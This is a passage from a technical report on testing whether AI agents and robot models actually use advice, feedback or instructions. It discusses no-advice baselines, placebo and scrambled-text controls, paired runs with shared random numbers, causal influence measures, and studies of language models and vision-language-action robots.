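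The two sets of runs should differ only in the advice. This is easy to get wrong when the advice follows a failure, because the agent then gets another attempt as well as the advice. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which language models tried to solve puzzles with varying amounts of feedback between attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini both reached their best success rate, 18%, when the researchers only saved the models' progress and prompted them again. Comparing the feedback runs with a single unaided attempt would therefore have overstated the benefit of the feedback.

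### Revising faulty answers

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, avoided this problem by asking for a revision in both conditions. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions from real users, on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to plant a fault in each answer in four ways. It swapped a cause with its effect, left out an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. For example, a command for clearing inactive accounts from a database might lose the words that limit it to inactive accounts, and so delete every account.

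This produced 2,000 faulty answers. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote feedback on how to fix each fault, using the short, careless style of someone typing on a phone. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every faulty answer once with the feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and judged whether each revision had fixed the fault.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of feedback that people gave chatbots in real conversations. They left out praise and personal preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

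| Who wrote the feedback | Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Share of remaining room gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| A model | smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Real users | larger | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Real users | smaller | 26% | 53% | 36% |

In 86.3% of cases, the larger model's unaided revision satisfied feedback that it had never seen. The feedback itself added 9.3 percentage points, compared with 35.2 for the smaller model, which makes it look almost four times as useful to the smaller one. But the larger model had only 13.7 points left to gain. The last column takes this into account:

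(rate with feedback − rate without) / (100% − rate without).

By this measure, the two models gained similar amounts from the planted-fault feedback. The smaller model's figures come from the paper's text. One of the paper's tables gives 49.2% and 80.8% instead, but those figures make the share 62%, so the discrepancy matters little here.

The share assumes that a perfect reviser could fix every fault. It also assumes that the model, when given feedback, still makes every fix it would have made alone. We can check the second assumption against the case counts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report 205 planted faults that the larger model fixed only with feedback. If they scored all 2,000 answers, the model left 274 faults unfixed on its own, and the feedback led it to fix 75% of those. But the net gain of 9.3 points is only 186 answers, so in about 19 cases the model fixed the fault without feedback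 but not with it. Subtracting those cases lowers the 75% to 68%.

The same calculation doesn't work for the smaller model. The paper reports 574 faults that this model fixed only with feedback, but its net gain would be at least 632 answers out of 2,000, and a net gain can't exceed the number of answers that improved. Some answers must be missing from the count, which is also a reason to treat the calculation for the larger model as approximate.

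Not every model closes around two thirds of its gap to 100%, either. In a smaller test on about 400 planted faults, a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, went from 48.5% to 54.7%, which closed only 12% of the gap.

The results on real feedback are the most relevant to human advisers, but the measurement is much less reliable. When human annotators checked samples of Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements, Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for planted faults and only 0.24 for real feedback. Real users also often complain without giving the correct answer, so its judgement can show at most that the revision responded to the complaint, which is conformance and may not be an improvement. The results suggest that human feedback helps these models too, but the exact percentages are probably unreliable.

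### Judges that prefer the unfixed answer

Testers often have no known fault to check, so they ask a model which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with their pairs of revisions, again using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. When the larger model revised planted faults, the judge rated the revision made without feedback as better in 37.8% of pairs, the one made with feedback as better in 27.2%, and the rest as ties.

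That isn't necessarily a mistake, because in most of these pairs both revisions had fixed the fault. The researchers therefore looked at just the pairs in which only the revision with feedback had fixed it.

| Who wrote the feedback | Reviser | Pairs | Judge preferred the fixed answer | Judge preferred the unfixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | larger | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% |
| A model | smaller | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% |
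| Real users | larger | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Real users | smaller | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% |

When an original answer was paired with a copy that differed only by a planted fault, the judge chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. But two revisions of the same answer differ in many ways, and the judge chose between them without seeing the feedback. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, while those made with feedback contained more content changes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge was biased towards polish.

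The judge may also be unable to see the fault. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of pairs where it had fixed the same fault itself without help, and in 72.2% of pairs where it had needed the feedback. So a model that needs feedback to fix a fault is also somewhat worse at recognising that another model has fixed it. This makes a model judge less reliable for measuring the benefit of advice when the advice supplied something that models lack.

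The size of the bias is uncertain for real feedback, because the 215 and 274 pairs depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro's own judgements of which revisions had fixed the problem, and those judgements agreed poorly with human annotators. Some of the preferences that seemed wrong may have been right. People did not check the preferences directly because they found the long answers too difficult to compare.

When the adviser has named a specific fault, it seems better to show the judge the advice and ask whether the revision fixed that fault. A judge that sees only the two answers may report that useful advice made the answer worse.

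### How far models fall short of full use

The no-advice baseline gives a floor, but it also helps to know the largest gain the advice could have produced. A gain of ten points is most of a possible 12 but only a fifth of a possible 50. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated such an upper limit by giving language models nearly the best feedback possible.

A model first attempted a problem. If it failed, a second model that had the correct answer, and usually a worked solution, explained what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. The first model then received all its previous attempts and the feedback on them, and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The problems included trivia, competition mathematics and five-digit multiplication, and the models included Claude 3.7 and several versions of Llama. All of the models improved, but they levelled off below the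 accuracy they would have reached if they had fully used the feedback.

The target can be below 100%, because some of the feedback was poor. To find out how often this was the problem, Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to sort the failures that remained after the last round. It assigned each one to feedback resistance (the model did not properly take in good feedback), to poor feedback, or to some other cause, such as an ambiguous question or an answer in the wrong format. If a model ends with accuracy A, and resistance accounts for a share *r* of its remaining errors, then full use of the feedback would bring it to

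A + r(1 − A).

For example, if a model ends at 80% and resistance causes 65% of its errors, it could have reached 93%. Resistance caused 63% to 100% of Claude 3.7's errors, depending on the problem set and whether the model could reason at length before answering. Two people independently labelled 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini's labels on 96% of them.

The label "resistance" doesn't distinguish, though, between neglecting feedback, rejecting it, and trying but failing to follow it. One of the published examples looks like a reasonable rejection. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answered wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. It was then told that a different crop came first, but not which one. The model answered wheat again, which is defensible even if it doesn't match the answer key.

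The failures on multiple-choice questions are harder to excuse. Each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, has four options, so a model that avoided the options it had already tried would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it understood nothing else in the feedback. Claude 3.7 still had GPQA questions wrong after ten rounds, so it must have repeated answers it had been told were wrong, unless it failed to give a valid answer. When the researchers had two Llama models generate 25 answers per round and discarded any that the model had already given, accuracy rose but stayed below the target.

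Jiang and colleagues also found that models resisted feedback more when they were confident. They asked a model the same question 50 times, grouped the identical answers, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p,

where *p* is the probability of each group. If 90% of the probability is on one answer and 10% on another, H is about 0.33. If the split is even, H is about 0.69. At the lowest entropies, the models gained almost none of their remaining room. At higher entropies, they gained 40% to 80% of it. But the researchers describe drawing the 50 answers with the feedback already in the prompt. A model that ignores the feedback will tend to repeat its old answer and so have low entropy, which means that the measure of confidence partly reflects the resistance it is supposed to explain.

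### Whether newer models use feedback better

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models, with a teacher model that knew the solution. Larger models gained more, but all of them left many of the hard problems unsolved after several turns of feedback. The teacher gave away the answer in only about 0.3% of cases. The paper counts a problem as solved if the model has got it right on any turn so far. That count cannot fall as turns are added, even if the feedback is useless, so its rise is weak evidence that the feedback helped.

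Klissarov and colleagues' training experiments are more informative. They trained Gemma 3 12B on mathematics problems in two main ways, rewarding it either for correct first answers or for eventually reaching the correct answer with a teacher's help. Both improved its first attempts by about the same amount, but only the model trained with a teacher pulled further ahead on each later turn. Using feedback therefore seems to be at least partly a separate skill from solving problems, and the untrained model's shortfall was not only a lack of problem-solving ability. They also observed that models without training with a teacher tended to repeat their first answers.

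*Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) also reports that reasoning models often ignored correct solutions that the researchers had given them. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) found that eight newer reasoning models improved by an average of 5.6% over no feedback when they wrote their own feedback, and by 11.1% when the feedback came from checking their answers or running their code. These models did use feedback, but the gains alone don't show how much of it they missed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are no longer the strongest models, and it is unclear how much feedback current models miss.

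Two differences between the tests may explain why these results are not in line with the 95.6% that Gemini 3 Flash achieved on planted faults. In that test the feedback stated the fix, while the teachers in the other tests left the model to work out the answer. The planted faults also weren't the reviser's own mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model favours an answer it recognises as its own, so correcting someone else's mistake may be easier. Human advice varies in both respects, so neither result is a good general estimate of how much of it a model will use.

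### Two continuations from one saved state

In the experiments so far, the advice came after a complete answer. A robot or a web-searching agent may receive it halfway through a task, and by then two separate runs have usually taken different paths. A tester can remove this difference by saving the state of the agent and its surroundings just before the advice arrives, then continuing once with the advice and once without. Saving the state also helps with agents that decide when to ask for help, because both continuations start from the same request.

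Chance can still separate the continuations. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random, so it may act differently even if the advice has no effect. In an appendix to their study of trained advisers, Polezhaev and colleagues describe a way to reduce this noise by sharing random numbers. For each possible word *v*, the program draws a random number g(v) from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution. The model then picks the word with the highest value of

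ln q(v) + g(v),

where q(v) is its probability. This procedure selects each word with exactly the right probability, and both continuations use the same random numbers.

Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors in this way. Without advice, it goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. Advice to go left raises the probability of left to 0.7. On one trip, the robot draws the random numbers 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right.

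| | Score for left | Score for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | ln 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.42 | ln 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.21 | right |
| With advice | ln 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.14 | ln 0.3 + 0.3 = −0.90 | left |

Since the random numbers are the same, the change of route must come from the advice. Over many trips, the paired choices will differ 30% of the time, which equals the change in probability. With separate random numbers, they would differ 54% of the time. If the advice changed nothing, the choices would never differ with shared random numbers, but they would still differ on 48% of trips with separate ones.

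Pairing can also make differences in success easier to measure. If X is the result with advice and Y the result without it, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Suppose the continuations with and without the advice each succeed half the time. If they are independent, the variance of the difference between their results is 0.5. If their results have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.1, and a tester needs only a fifth as many pairs for the same precision.

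This advantage tends to shrink as the continuations diverge. The program matches random numbers by position, so the fiftieth word gets the same numbers with the advice as without it. But once one continuation takes a different action or adds a few words, the fiftieth word may be part of a search query in one and a final answer in the other. Sharing random numbers then does little to keep the two alike. A website or simulated customer may also respond differently. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that sharing random numbers reduces the variance only if the paired results are positively correlated, and they did not measure how much correlation remained by the end of a task. The method is therefore probably most useful for detecting influence on the next few actions.

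To measure how much the advice helps over a whole task, a tester can do many independent runs from the saved state, some with the advice and some without, and compare the average results. If the agent succeeds about half the time, having an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly 1,600 runs with the advice and 1,600 without.

Nobody can reset a hospital corridor to an earlier state, so with a physical robot the closest alternative is to toss a coin before each trip to decide whether the porter gives advice. Busy mornings and quiet afternoons should then be spread about evenly between the advised and unadvised trips.

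### Help and harm that cancel

In a well-run comparison, a reliable positive difference in average success shows that the advice helped the agent overall, but a difference of zero doesn't show that the advice had no influence. Suppose the robot delivers on 80 of 100 trips without advice, and the porter always says "go left". On 15 mornings, this advice keeps the robot away from a crowd and turns a failed delivery into a success. On 15 afternoons, it sends the robot into a cleaning crew and turns a success into a failure. The robot still delivers on 80 trips, although the advice changed the outcome of 30.

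Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results may include an example of this. They tested weaker feedback that only said the answer was wrong, such as "Nope." With this feedback, the share of faults the larger model fixed rose by about six percentage points in three of the four categories, but fell from 84.8% to 79.6% for swapped causes and effects. The average gain of 3.2 points hides this fall, though with about 100 answers in each category, the fall could also be due to chance.

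Reporting results separately for different kinds of task can reveal such patterns. Looking for them in single pairs of runs is riskier, because an agent's results vary from run to run even when the advice has no effect. If the robot has an 80% chance of success on every trip, with or without advice, then two independent sets of 100 trips will differ on about 32. The advice will appear to have helped on about 16 of those trips and done harm on the other 16. A tester can estimate this random variation by running the no-advice baseline twice and comparing the results. Such variation may explain some of the 19 or so faults that the larger model apparently failed to fix because of the feedback.

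Even a large and reliable benefit doesn't show that the agent used the content of the advice. Feedback that only marked the answer as wrong still raised the smaller model's rate by about ten points. For both models, the gain from this feedback was roughly a third of the gain from feedback that explained the fix. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from making the model check its work more carefully. A comparison with no advice can't separate this effect from the effect of the explanation. Separating them requires comparison runs in which the agent receives placebo advice, which looks like the real advice but contains none of its content.

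## Changing the content of the advice

Suppose the delivery robot reaches its goal in 80 of 100 runs without a note from the porter, in 86 with a note about watering plants, and in 90 with the porter's directions. The robot succeeds in ten more runs with the directions than with no note, but the content of the directions accounts for only about four of those, because a note with no directions in it already adds six.

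The note about plants is placebo advice. Like feedback that only marks an answer as wrong, it might lead a language model to work more carefully. If an agent trains with text, the extra inputs may also require a larger network, which can learn more even if the text is useless. Extra text can also distract an agent, in which case a comparison with the no-advice baseline understates how useful the content is.

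### What each replacement tests

Researchers can change the content of advice in several ways while keeping some of its form. The table applies these changes to the note "Go down the left corridor, then slow down at the door."

| Replacement | What the robot might receive | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The heading "Advice from the porter", with nothing below it | Everything except the sign that there is advice |
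| Filler | The heading, then "\*\*\* … ###" | All meaning, but not the presence of text |
| Irrelevant | "Water the plants on Monday, then close the window." | The connection with the task, but not fluent language |
| Shuffled | "Slow down at the door, then go down the left corridor." | The order of the steps, but not the steps |
| Corrupted | "Go down the #### corridor, then slow down at the door." | Some of the words |

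Each replacement tests something different. If the robot does worse with the shuffled note, the order of the steps probably mattered. If it does equally well, it may still have used both steps, because it can't reach the door before it enters the corridor. The corrupted note still contains half the advice, and a robot that can see only one open corridor doesn't need the missing word. So an unchanged score after shuffling or corruption is weak evidence that the robot ignored the advice. Irrelevant text and filler are closer to placebos, but irrelevant text might mislead the robot, and filler doesn't look like anything a porter would write. Using more than one replacement is therefore safer.

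### A game manual with its words scrambled

Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) used an early control of this kind in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*. They gave a game-playing agent the official manual for the strategy game Civilization II, written for human players. One passage recommends building a city on plains or grassland with a river running through it.

At each step of the game, the agent ran 500 short simulations to estimate which actions led to high scores. It picked the sentence of the manual that seemed most relevant to the situation and predicted which words described actions and which described the situation. A neural network combined these predictions with facts about the game to estimate the value of each action. The agent learned all of this from the simulated scores, starting with every parameter at zero.

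Branavan and colleagues ran 200 games against the game's built-in opponent and counted how many each version of the agent won within 100 steps.

| Agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| Simple model without text | 17.3% |
| Neural network without text | 26.1% |
| Full network with a scrambled manual | 40.3% |
| Full network with the real manual | 53.7% |

The scrambled manual contained the same words as the real one in random positions, so the full network had the same capacity with either document. The real manual raised the win rate by 27.6 percentage points over the better agent without text, while the scrambled one raised it by 14.2, about half as much. The 13.4-point difference between the two manuals is a better estimate of what the content added.

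It may be a little too low, because the scrambled manual still had some usable content. It contained words like "city" and "build", and the agent compared the words in each sentence with the names of things in the game. An unrelated document would have removed more of this content. The researchers used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* only to test whether the agent could recognise relevant text. When they mixed these sentences with an equal number from the manual, so that guessing would give 50%, the agent picked manual sentences 71.8% of the time overall and 94.2% of the time in the first 25 steps.

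The manual also mattered more early in the game than later. When Branavan and colleagues took it away after step 50, the agent still won 53.3% of its games. They attribute this to the manual's focus on the opening, since it was written for first-time players. A tester who changed the text only in the second half of the game would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the agent never used the manual.

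### Agents that read their own past

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tried all five kinds of replacement on language-model agents that keep records of earlier tasks and read some of those records before starting a new task. The models' parameters stay fixed, so the agents can learn from experience only through text.

This text is either raw experience, meaning step-by-step records of successful attempts, or condensed experience, meaning short lessons such as looking up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. The agents produced all of it except one set of example records, which the researchers describe as human-curated. The study is therefore mainly about how agents treat their own notes, and its results may not apply to advice from humans.

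The researchers tested four systems (ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory) in nine environments, which included factual questions, mathematics, simulated household tasks and websites. The abstract gives the number of language models as 13, while the description of the experiments gives 10 but names 13.

Changing the raw records often did a lot of damage, while changing the lessons usually did little. The table shows some results on 134 household tasks for G-Memory, in which several agents share a memory.

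| Model | What the researchers changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Nothing | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Replaced the human-curated records with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Emptied the agents' own records | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Replaced the lessons with filler | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Nothing | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Shuffled the agents' own records | 47.0% |

Qwen completed only one fewer task out of 134 when researchers replaced its lessons with meaningless symbols. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in ExpeL, scored 53% on a set of factual questions with its normal lessons and between 47% and 56% when the researchers changed them. Larger models did better overall but didn't depend more on the lessons. In ExpeL, each model writes its own lessons, and larger models should write better ones, so Zhao and colleagues argue that poor lessons can't be the only reason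 the models depend so little on them.

The records may have had more effect than the lessons partly because they show exactly which commands the environment accepts. If so, a human adviser might influence an agent more with a worked example than with a general rule, but the study didn't compare the two forms for human advice.

ReasoningBank shows most clearly why removing the advice is not a sufficient test. It gives the agent lessons but no raw records, so the agent cannot rely on the records instead. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed fewer tasks in all four groups of website tasks. But when they replaced the lessons with corrupted text, irrelevant text or filler, its success rate barely fell and sometimes rose. Anyone who had only removed the lessons would have concluded that the agent used their content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain may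 instead come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. They also found no consistent loss in three other models when they changed the content.

The corrupted lessons are the weakest part of this evidence. In the published example, the researchers replaced a few words with error labels and left the rest readable, including the advice to look up the exact name, so an agent that relied on that lesson could still have followed it. The results for irrelevant text and filler don't have this problem.

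### Why the lessons had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that the lessons are often vague or don't fit the task. To study this, they looked at website tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In 62% to 79% of these failures by Qwen3-32B, depending on the website, a lesson had drawn the agent away from its goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash more often relied on outdated assumptions about a page or jumped to a conclusion without checking.

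Another proposed cause is that the models give lessons little weight compared with other text. The researchers used a gradient-based method to estimate how sensitive the output was to each part of the prompt. The lessons scored low throughout the network, the raw records scored somewhat higher, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers.

The last proposed cause is that the models can sometimes answer correctly without the records or lessons. On one set of 100 factual questions, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with normal records and lessons. It answered between 63 and 65 correctly under seven different changes to the records or the lessons, so even the raw records made no visible difference on this set.

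This third cause is a particular reason for caution about human advice. A lesson that a model wrote for itself probably contains little that the model couldn't work out again. But a porter may know that the lift is broken, and the robot can't work that out from general knowledge.

The first two causes are also hard to reconcile, because a lesson that draws an agent away from its goal has clearly influenced that agent. So at least some of the lessons that seemed to have no effect on average may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

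### Interruptions without a message

Advice that arrives in the middle of a task also interrupts the agent, and the interruption may have its own effect. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the interruption from that of the advice. They trained a small language model as a critic that predicts when an agent is about to fail. When the critic predicted failure, their program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. They then repeated the interventions without the message. The table gives the share of 100 factual questions that each agent answered correctly.

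| Agent | Intervention | With message | Without message | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | Undo the action | 54.7% | 53.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Add a warning | 49.7% | 52.0% | 57.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | Undo the action | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | Add a warning | 71.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the warning distracted Qwen and gave GLM a useful signal, but the differences look too small to support that. GLM's success rate without any intervention varied from 66% to 74% over three repetitions. The paper's main results list GLM's rate with the added warning as 66.7% instead of 71.0%, a discrepancy larger than any effect of the message. It is also unclear what remains of a warning once its text is gone. Undoing the action is a cleaner test, and the message made a difference of only one or two points in that case.

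A more detailed message had larger effects. The researchers replaced the generic warning with a short explanation, written by the agent's own model, of what might be wrong with the action. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without intervention. The success rate of a third agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 36.7% to 24.7%, and its rate without intervention was 64.0%. The explanation was presumably longer as well as more specific, so its content may not be the only reason for the change.

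The timing of advice can also carry information. If the porter speaks only when something is wrong, the robot can learn that something is wrong without understanding the words. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes artificial agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took, regardless of what they said. Placebo advice sent at the same moments as the real advice still carries this timing information.

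A tester can remove the effect of timing by sending messages at random times. Vasudev and colleagues did something similar with their interruptions, which undid Qwen's actions. Qwen answered 51.0% of the questions correctly when the critic chose the moments to interrupt, and 49.0% when the interruptions were equally frequent but random. The critic's choice of moments therefore added little, even though the critic predicted failures accurately.

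### Unchanged scores can hide changed actions

Zhao and colleagues define an agent's use of experience as faithful if changing the experience changes the agent's behaviour. But most of their evidence consists of success rates, which can stay the same when the agent's actions change.

One of the paper's examples shows how much a score can miss. An agent on a shopping website had to find the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. Without lessons, it opened an order's details before answering. With lessons, it cited one against opening the details if the total was already visible, and answered straight from the list. The paper marks the first run as a success and the second as a failure. But another example in the paper dates the order reported in the first run to May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. The marking may well be wrong, but the two runs clearly took different actions.

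Changed outcomes can also cancel out in the average. Vasudev and colleagues describe this with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the intervention, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d.

In a pilot on 50 household tasks, *p* was about 0.89, *r* about 0.12 and *d* about 0.56. The formula gives a gain of about five percentage points, although the outcome differed on about 17% of the tasks. Some of those differences probably came from random variation between runs.

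Small tests can also miss real effects. In ExpeL, Claude answered only 100 questions in each condition. If the conditions were independent, the difference between two success rates near 50% would have a standard error of about seven points, so a five-point loss from changing the lessons could easily go unnoticed.

### Positive listening and causal influence

Measuring actions directly avoids some of these problems. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) studied artificial agents that can learn to send each other messages. They distinguish positive signaling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes the receiving agent's behaviour. Formally, an agent shows positive listening, which this report calls influence, if at least one message changes its expected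 behaviour compared with a blank message.

Their measure of it is the causal influence of communication, or CIC. The tester puts the agent in a situation, tries each possible message, and records the probability of each next action. For that situation,

CIC = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) · p(a | m) · ln( p(a | m) / p(a) ),

where p(m) is the probability that the sender sends message *m*, p(a | m) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* after receiving it, and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over the messages, weighted by p(m). The tester then averages the result over many situations.

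Suppose the porter is equally likely to say "go left" or "go right", and the robot can only turn left or right. The table compares four robots.

| Robot | Goes left after "go left" | Goes left after "go right" | CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the porter | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Follows partly | 90% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Always obeys | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 100% | 0.69 |

Like the first robot, the second goes left 60% of the time on average. The contribution to its CIC is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, after "go left", and 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18, after "go right". Its CIC is the average of the two, about 0.21. The disobedient robot also reaches the highest possible value in this example, ln 2 or about 0.69, because CIC measures how much the advice influences a robot's actions, not whether the robot follows it.

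The tester must calculate CIC separately for each situation before averaging. If a robot obeys the porter every morning and does the opposite every afternoon, it goes left equally often after either message over the whole day. Pooling the day's records therefore gives a CIC of zero, even though the porter's message determined every turn. Lowe and colleagues criticise an earlier measure for this reason.

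Their experiment shows why signaling and listening need separate tests. Two agents exchanged messages before choosing actions in simple games with changing payoffs. The messages predicted the sender's next action, so the agents appeared to be communicating. But in games with two actions, the CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of cases, and in games with eight actions in 99.9%. (The published minimum is 1.386 for the smaller games, which equals ln 4 for their four messages, so these values seem to include a constant that the formula above doesn't produce.)

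The researchers then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random one before delivery. In the smaller games, these agents earned an average reward of 1.42, compared with 1.43 for agents that received the real messages. The new agents' messages still predicted their senders' actions about as well as before, even though no agent received them. Lowe and colleagues traced the pattern to the network's design, which used the same layers to choose actions and messages.

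This simple form of CIC covers only the next action, so it would miss the effect of "slow down at the door" if the tester measured the robot's behaviour at the junction. Written advice also has too many possible wordings to test them all, so the tester has to choose a few, and the result depends on which ones.

### When changed text confuses the agent

If an agent acts differently after a tester changes the advice, it has reacted to the new text, but it may not have used the original. Suppose the robot ignores all clear directions but stops whenever it receives text it can't interpret. It might make 80 deliveries without a note, 80 with the porter's directions and 65 with a scrambled version. Comparing only the last two figures would suggest that the robot depended on the directions, but it made just as many deliveries without them.

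Some of the large effects in Zhao's study may have a similar explanation. The published example of a shuffled record begins with confirmation that the answer is correct, followed by the final answer and then the searches. An agent that imitates this record might answer before searching. Irrelevant records might similarly lead it to copy the wrong actions. The fall from 78.4% to 47.8% could therefore combine the loss of good examples with harm from bad ones. If agents do worse with irrelevant records than with no records, the difference is harm caused by the irrelevant records.

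Like removing the advice, replacing it with blank text may harm an agent that trained with it. Lowe and colleagues warn that setting messages to zero after training can make a neural network fail even if the messages never contained useful information. They recommend training separate agents with and without messages. But Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a drop in success without the message channel doesn't prove that the agents were communicating either, since the channel's extra capacity may have helped them learn.

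Branavan's control deals with both problems. The agent with the scrambled manual had the same network capacity and trained with the scrambled text from the beginning, so the text was not a sudden change. This approach is rarely practical for large language models because retraining them is too expensive. Testers can still compare several placebos, including one that reads like ordinary advice for a different task.

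Researchers can also replace the advice with equally sensible advice, such as "go right" instead of "go left". Confusion could make a robot hesitate or wander, but is unlikely to send it down whichever corridor the new advice names.

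## Changing the instructions given to robots

Swapping one sensible instruction for another has become a common way to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Most of these instructions define the task ("put the bowl on the plate") and so are not advice. But testers could apply the same methods to advice, and a robot that hardly responds to instructions about what to do will probably respond even less to suggestions about how to do it.

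### When the scene gives the task away

These models mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, each labelled with an instruction. People often record one task many times in the same setting. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that a model can then infer the task from what it sees. If every demonstration with a cabinet in view shows it being opened, the model can learn to open cabinets without reading the instruction.

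They express this as a limit on what the demonstrations can teach:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where *v* is the camera's view, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. The left side measures how closely the instruction and the action are related, beyond what the scene already explains. If ten instructions are equally common in a scene, the right side is ln 10, or about 2.3. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, both sides are zero, and a model can imitate the demonstrations equally well with or without reading.

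Lian and colleagues trained a model on images alone to see how well it could do without language. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in four groups.

| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
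|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal group is different because its ten tasks share one scene, so a model can't identify the task without the instruction. The 9.8% success rate is about what choosing among the ten tasks at random would give.

This comparison shows which tasks require language, but not that the model trained with instructions ignored them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, came closer to testing that by removing the instruction from models trained with it. Average success on the same four groups fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0, an earlier version of π0.5.

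OpenVLA-OFT can evidently do many of these tasks without the text. π0's large drop is harder to interpret. That model may have depended on the words, or the blank instruction may have disrupted it, as blanked messages can disrupt agents trained with messages. OpenVLA-OFT might also rely on the scene alone only when the instruction is blank. To find out, a tester has to give it an instruction that conflicts with what the scene suggests.

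### Asking for something else in the same scene

Fang and colleagues changed robots' instructions using a benchmark called LIBERO-CF. It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but asks for other feasible tasks, such as picking up an object that was only in the background during training. They call these instructions counterfactual. Each model attempted each of the benchmark's 50 tasks 50 times. The researchers recorded whether the robot touched the requested object, whether it completed the requested task, and whether it completed the scene's original training task.

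| Model | Success with ordinary instructions | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column is the most informative. A model can fail at a new task without having ignored the request. *Language2Drive* (2026), a study of driving models, notes that a model may distinguish two requests and still be unable to carry out one of them. But a robot that competently completes the old task when asked for a different one has a problem other than poor motor skill.

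When Fang and colleagues also removed the old task's object from the scenes in one group of tasks, average success at the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore already do some of these tasks, although the less cluttered scenes may also have made them easier.

A real robot arm running π0.5 behaved similarly. The researchers trained it with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When asked for the left cup, it went for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials, and when asked for the right cup, it did so in 7 of 10.

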